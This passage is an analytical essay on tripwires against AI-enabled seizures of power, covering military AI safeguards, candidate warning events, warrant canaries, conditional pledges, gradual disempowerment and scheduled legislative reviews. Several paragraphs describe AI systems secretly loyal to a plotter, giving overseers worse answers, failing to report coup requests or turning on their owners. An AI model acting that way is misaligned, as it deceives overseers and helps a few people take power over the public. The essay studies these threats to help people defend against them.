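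By the time a ruler uses automated force, the people who might have refused orders have already been replaced. A tripwire may therefore have to respond to the replacement itself. But governments also replace staff with software for good reasons, so a better signal would be replacement without a safeguard. Forethought suggests several safeguards for military AI, including approval of large operations by more than one official, several independent suppliers, and an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. If a government had publicly promised these safeguards, replacing an armed unit's soldiers and removing its second approver would be a much clearer warning than replacing the soldiers alone.

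### Power may stay dispersed, and robots may come late

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives reasons to doubt that any small group will get this far. AI that improves AI may bring only modest gains, so that no developer pulls far ahead. Competition could put capable models in everyone's hands. Voters, journalists and wealthy people have a lot to lose and would resist if they could tell what was happening. A plotter might also fear that the AI would turn on its owner.

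Most of these points concern the danger that a few people have exclusive access to the best AI. They are less reassuring about a head of state who wants obedient systems, because that leader could buy them from several evenly matched companies. Having many suppliers protects the public only if they refuse together, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not refuse together in February 2026.

Physical work may also take longer to automate than office work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match humans at every task. Soldiers, police and electricians could then still refuse orders after AI had replaced analysts and clerks. Armies also buy new technology slowly, which worries Hadshar because an army with little practice in vetting it might adopt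 it suddenly when war threatens. She adds that small forces have carried out coups, so a plotter might need to automate only part of an army.

The delay in automating physical work is probably the best protection people have, but it does not apply to everyone whose refusal matters. Officials who run elections, audit budgets and review warrants work at desks, so AI could replace them before it replaces any soldiers.

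### Eight candidate events

The next table lists eight events that people might agree to treat as tripwires, with ratings based on the author's judgement. "Warning" means the time people would have before resistance became much harder.

| Event | Visibility | Ambiguity | Who could certify it | Warning | Innocent explanation | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election suspended because of an AI-related emergency | High | Medium | Courts, rival parties | Weeks or months | A real attack on the voter register | Medium: repeated short delays |
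| Armed autonomous systems deployed against civilians | High | Low | Witnesses, doctors, journalists | Almost none | An armed attack in progress | Medium: a nominal human operator |
| Military AI placed under one person's command | Low | Medium | Legislators and auditors with clearance | Months or years | Faster defence in wartime | High: a chain of command on paper only |
| Legal-compliance rules removed from government AI | Low | Medium | Suppliers, independent testers | Months or years | Too many mistaken refusals | High: a new reading of the law |
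| Independent auditors expelled | High | Medium | The auditors | Months or years | A leak or a conflict of interest | Medium: less access, same auditors |
| Automated detention without human review | Medium | Low | Judges, defence lawyers | Weeks | A backlog of cases | High: officials who approve everything |
| Bulk identification of protesters | Low | Medium | Courts, data-protection bodies | Weeks or months | A search for violent offenders | High: later searches, bought data |
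| Frontier AI reserved for one faction | Low | High | Legislators from other parties | Months or years | Keeping dangerous tools from criminals | High: a weaker version for rivals |

A suspended election is the strongest candidate, for the reasons Fearon gave. Hadshar points out that the harm that would follow deters governments from cancelling elections today, but that this may change once people have no work to withhold. But a delay can be justified. New Zealand postponed its 2020 election by four weeks because of covid and then held it. Hong Kong's government gave the same reason for postponing an election by a year, and by the time people voted, only candidates whom the authorities had vetted as "patriots" could stand. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election over suspected manipulation on social media, and Romanians voted again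 the following May. A rule against every delay would have treated New Zealand like Hong Kong. A better rule might allow a single short delay if the new date is fixed and the main opposition parties consent.

The expulsion of auditors can give a long warning. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002, nearly four years before it first tested a bomb, and governments understood at once what the expulsion might mean. The public is less certain to react when auditors are removed at home. On one night in January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct in American federal agencies. Lawsuits followed, and a judge found that he had ignored the notice the law requires but did not reinstate them. There was no mass resistance. People are more likely to act if they know beforehand who the auditors are and why they matter.

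Armed machines facing a crowd would be an unmistakable tripwire, but it would come too late. A better one is a government's decision to authorize their use. In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases. Residents protested, and the supervisors reversed the decision a week later, before the police had used a robot this way. Forethought tentatively suggests a rule that fully autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used against a domestic uprising. The rule would be as simple as "no gas" in war, though a government could try to get around it by calling protesters foreign agents.

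Automated detention can be hard to detect. In one week of June 2017, a police data platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang flagged more than 24,000 people as suspicious, and the authorities sent over 15,000 of them to internment camps. The outside world learned these figures from leaked documents more than two years later. Officials had formally reviewed the cases, so a tripwire that required no human involvement at all would not have been triggered. It would be easier to check a rule that the authorities must bring every detainee before a judge within two days, along with a named official who can explain the decision. A lawyer or relative would know whether that had happened.

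Ordinary people could not observe a change in military command, the removal of legal rules or the reservation of the best AI for one faction. Even legislators with access might be deceived, because an AI system secretly loyal to someone else could give them worse answers than it gave that person. Such events are better suited to triggering an inquiry than a strike. A parliament could commit in advance to holding a public hearing within a week of any credible report of one. If the government blocked the hearing, the public would see that and could respond.

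Publishing such a list is risky. 80,000 Hours warns that attention to these risks could give power-seekers ideas, or start a scramble among rival groups to seize power first. Plotters can also learn from a published tripwire what to avoid. But people cannot coordinate around a secret tripwire, so the list has to be public and describe warning signs without explaining how to carry out a coup.

### Published rules, disclosure and insiders

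Publishing a statement of how AI should behave is the simplest way to make hidden changes easier to see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes". If a later version dropped that line, anyone could compare the two texts and ask why. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the document also makes commitments about training and deployment that go beyond directly measurable behaviour, so outsiders can't confirm all of it by questioning the model. A military version might also follow different rules. Forethought proposes that developers publish redacted rules for military AI and figures on how well the systems follow them.

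Forethought also wants companies to disclose what their internal models can do, who uses them and with how much computing power. Where publication would be dangerous, it recommends telling many of the company's own employees, independent auditors, the executive and legislators from every major party. Including every party matters most when the likely plotter is the head of government, who could suppress a report that went only to a government agency. Stix and colleagues propose similar reports to cleared staff and relevant agencies before a company starts using a powerful system internally. A narrower California law, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but exempts those summaries from public-records requests. The law defines catastrophe by deaths and property damage, so it may not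 cover a bloodless coup.

If disclosure fails, an employee may still speak up. Forethought calls for secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a failsafe. But automation weakens this safeguard too, because fewer employees would know of a plot. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one reports it is about 98 per cent with 200 such people, but about 18 per cent with 10. Forethought suggests having AI systems alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. This might make up for the missing employees, but not if the AI system had been trained to be loyal to the plotter.

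### The record of warrant canaries

A secrecy order can forbid people to say that something has happened. Some organisations have tried to get around this with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret order. They stop publishing it if they receive one. They hope that a court that can order people to stay silent will be less willing to order them to lie. But a court might treat stopping the statement as a forbidden disclosure. In 2015 Australia banned people from revealing even the absence of certain warrants for journalists' data.

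When an organisation drops its warrant canary, a statement that it has received no secret government orders, the change has tended to alarm people without telling them what happened. In 2013 Apple stated that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a US surveillance law. Later reports left the sentence out, and readers could not tell whether Apple had received an order or had merely changed its wording. Reddit dropped a similar statement in 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. The email provider Riseup let its canary lapse later that year. Its users worried for months before it explained that it had complied with two sealed warrants, one about an extortion ring and the other about ransomware. Canary Watch, which tracked these statements, closed after about a year, partly because organisations changed the wording and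 timing so often.

Canaries for AI would therefore need fixed wording, a fixed date and several signatories. Suppose three auditors each publish a monthly statement that they still have full access to a government's military AI, and each forgets one month in 60. If people relied on one auditor, they would get a false alarm about every five years. If they responded only when at least two statements were missing in the same month, forgetfulness alone would cause a false alarm about once a century. A ruler could still force auditors to keep signing, so at least one should be out of the ruler's reach.

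### Tools for finding out who else would act

People can infer from a missing statement that something may be wrong, but not whether others will respond. Software could help by collecting conditional pledges, such as "I will strike if half a million others do", and revealing them only when enough people have signed. Callisto, a service for survivors of sexual assault, similarly keeps each report encrypted until someone else names the same perpetrator.

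Pledges of this kind would solve the problem of the ten-person town, where each resident would protest if the other nine did but nobody would go first. A program with access to their thresholds could show them this, so nobody would have to protest alone. AI could also check reports from different cities, translate them and answer people's questions about the plan. Hadshar thinks such tools might let the majority coordinate faster than it ever has.

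She also warns that conditional pledges would help people who want to stage a coup. Ghana's generals, for example, could have used them against Acheampong in 1978. The people who run a pledge tool might refuse to help armed groups, but they would have to decide which groups those were.

Rulers could turn pledges against the people who make them. A stolen list of signatories would identify the opposition. A ruler could also use AI to invent hundreds of thousands of signatories. A few thousand real people would then turn up expecting a huge crowd, and the police would arrest them. People would need a way to prove that each signatory was real without revealing who it was. Until people trust such a system, unions, parties and churches may do better by counting their own members and comparing totals in private.

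### Power that drains away without an event

All these devices are meant to detect someone taking power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, firms and governments have less reason to look after people. Those that keep humans in charge may lose out to competitors that don't. The winners can then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

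Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this share could drift towards zero while the economy booms. People might live comfortably on dividends or state payments and still lose their influence over how the economy develops, and prosperity could make the loss hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

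Hadshar describes a version with clear beneficiaries. Elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with AI systems that favour the companies that built them. Unemployed voters back whoever offers the best payments, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment. She compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a democracy. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because it depends on oil less than the others do. If the second explanation is right, democracy would be less likely to survive in a country that comes to draw nearly all its revenue from AI.

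Hadshar worries that votes would stop affecting the important decisions, even if people kept the right to vote. She accepts that a democracy like the United States is unlikely to take this right away from people without jobs, since retired and unemployed people already vote.

Even Hungary's erosion in small steps produced dated laws, whereas here the steps would be thousands of separate hiring and purchasing decisions. Qureshi, who conducted the interview, lists reasons people might not coordinate against them: events may move too fast, information may be unreliable, wars and unemployment may take up everyone's attention, and those who could object may be getting rich. Hadshar adds that people may struggle to distinguish a permanent loss of power from ordinary corruption.

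### An index, or a date in the calendar

If there is no clear event, people could agree to act when an index reaches a set level. The index might combine labour's share of income, the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies, and the number of people whose refusal could still stop a military order. It could also track merged databases, weak oversight and overreliance on automation. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, finds that these can further authoritarianism under any regime and do not require very advanced AI. An index of AI capabilities alone would therefore miss them.

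An index can reveal a change too slow for people to notice from one year to the next. Suppose labour's share of income falls by one point a year, and each estimate is typically off by one point. The difference between two estimates then has a typical error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than one year's fall. After ten years, the fall is about seven times the error. People should therefore compare each figure with a fixed starting point rather than with the previous year's figure.

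But power is hard to measure directly. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone can carry out their will "despite resistance". As long as nobody resists, an index of power has to rely on indirect signs, which a government can falsify. Argentina's government took control of the national statistics institute in 2007 and for years reported much lower inflation than independent economists did.

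The larger problem is that people can't tell from a number what they should do. Since 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has moved the hands of its Doomsday Clock about two dozen times to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe, but no government is committed to act when they move. A threshold such as "half of all revenue from AI companies" would stand out, but life would feel no different on the day a country crossed it, and people who were getting richer would have little reason to strike.

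A scheduled public review seems more promising because it would create the event that is otherwise missing. Fearon's argument for a fixed election calendar applies here too. In Britain, Parliament must pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years or the legal basis for military discipline lapses, a rule that descends from the Declaration of Rights of 1689. A country could apply a similar rule to AI in its army, police and civil service. Permission to use it would expire every two years unless the legislature, including some opposition members, voted to renew it after a public hearing with the auditors. If a government cancelled the hearing or kept using the systems after permission had expired, the violation would be as clear as a cancelled election.

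The permission must expire unless the review renews it. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but an emergency continues if Congress does nothing and the president renews it each year. Congress neglected these reviews for decades, and presidents were still renewing the emergency over Iran more than 45 years after Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979.

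Legislators could also renew AI permissions out of habit, or on the advice of the systems under review. If well-informed voters kept electing people who did so, it would be hard to call the result a power grab, even if Kulveit and colleagues were right about where it led. The review would also become ineffective if a country could no longer function with the systems switched off. The country would have to keep enough trained soldiers, police and officials to take over, and the auditors could check this at each review.
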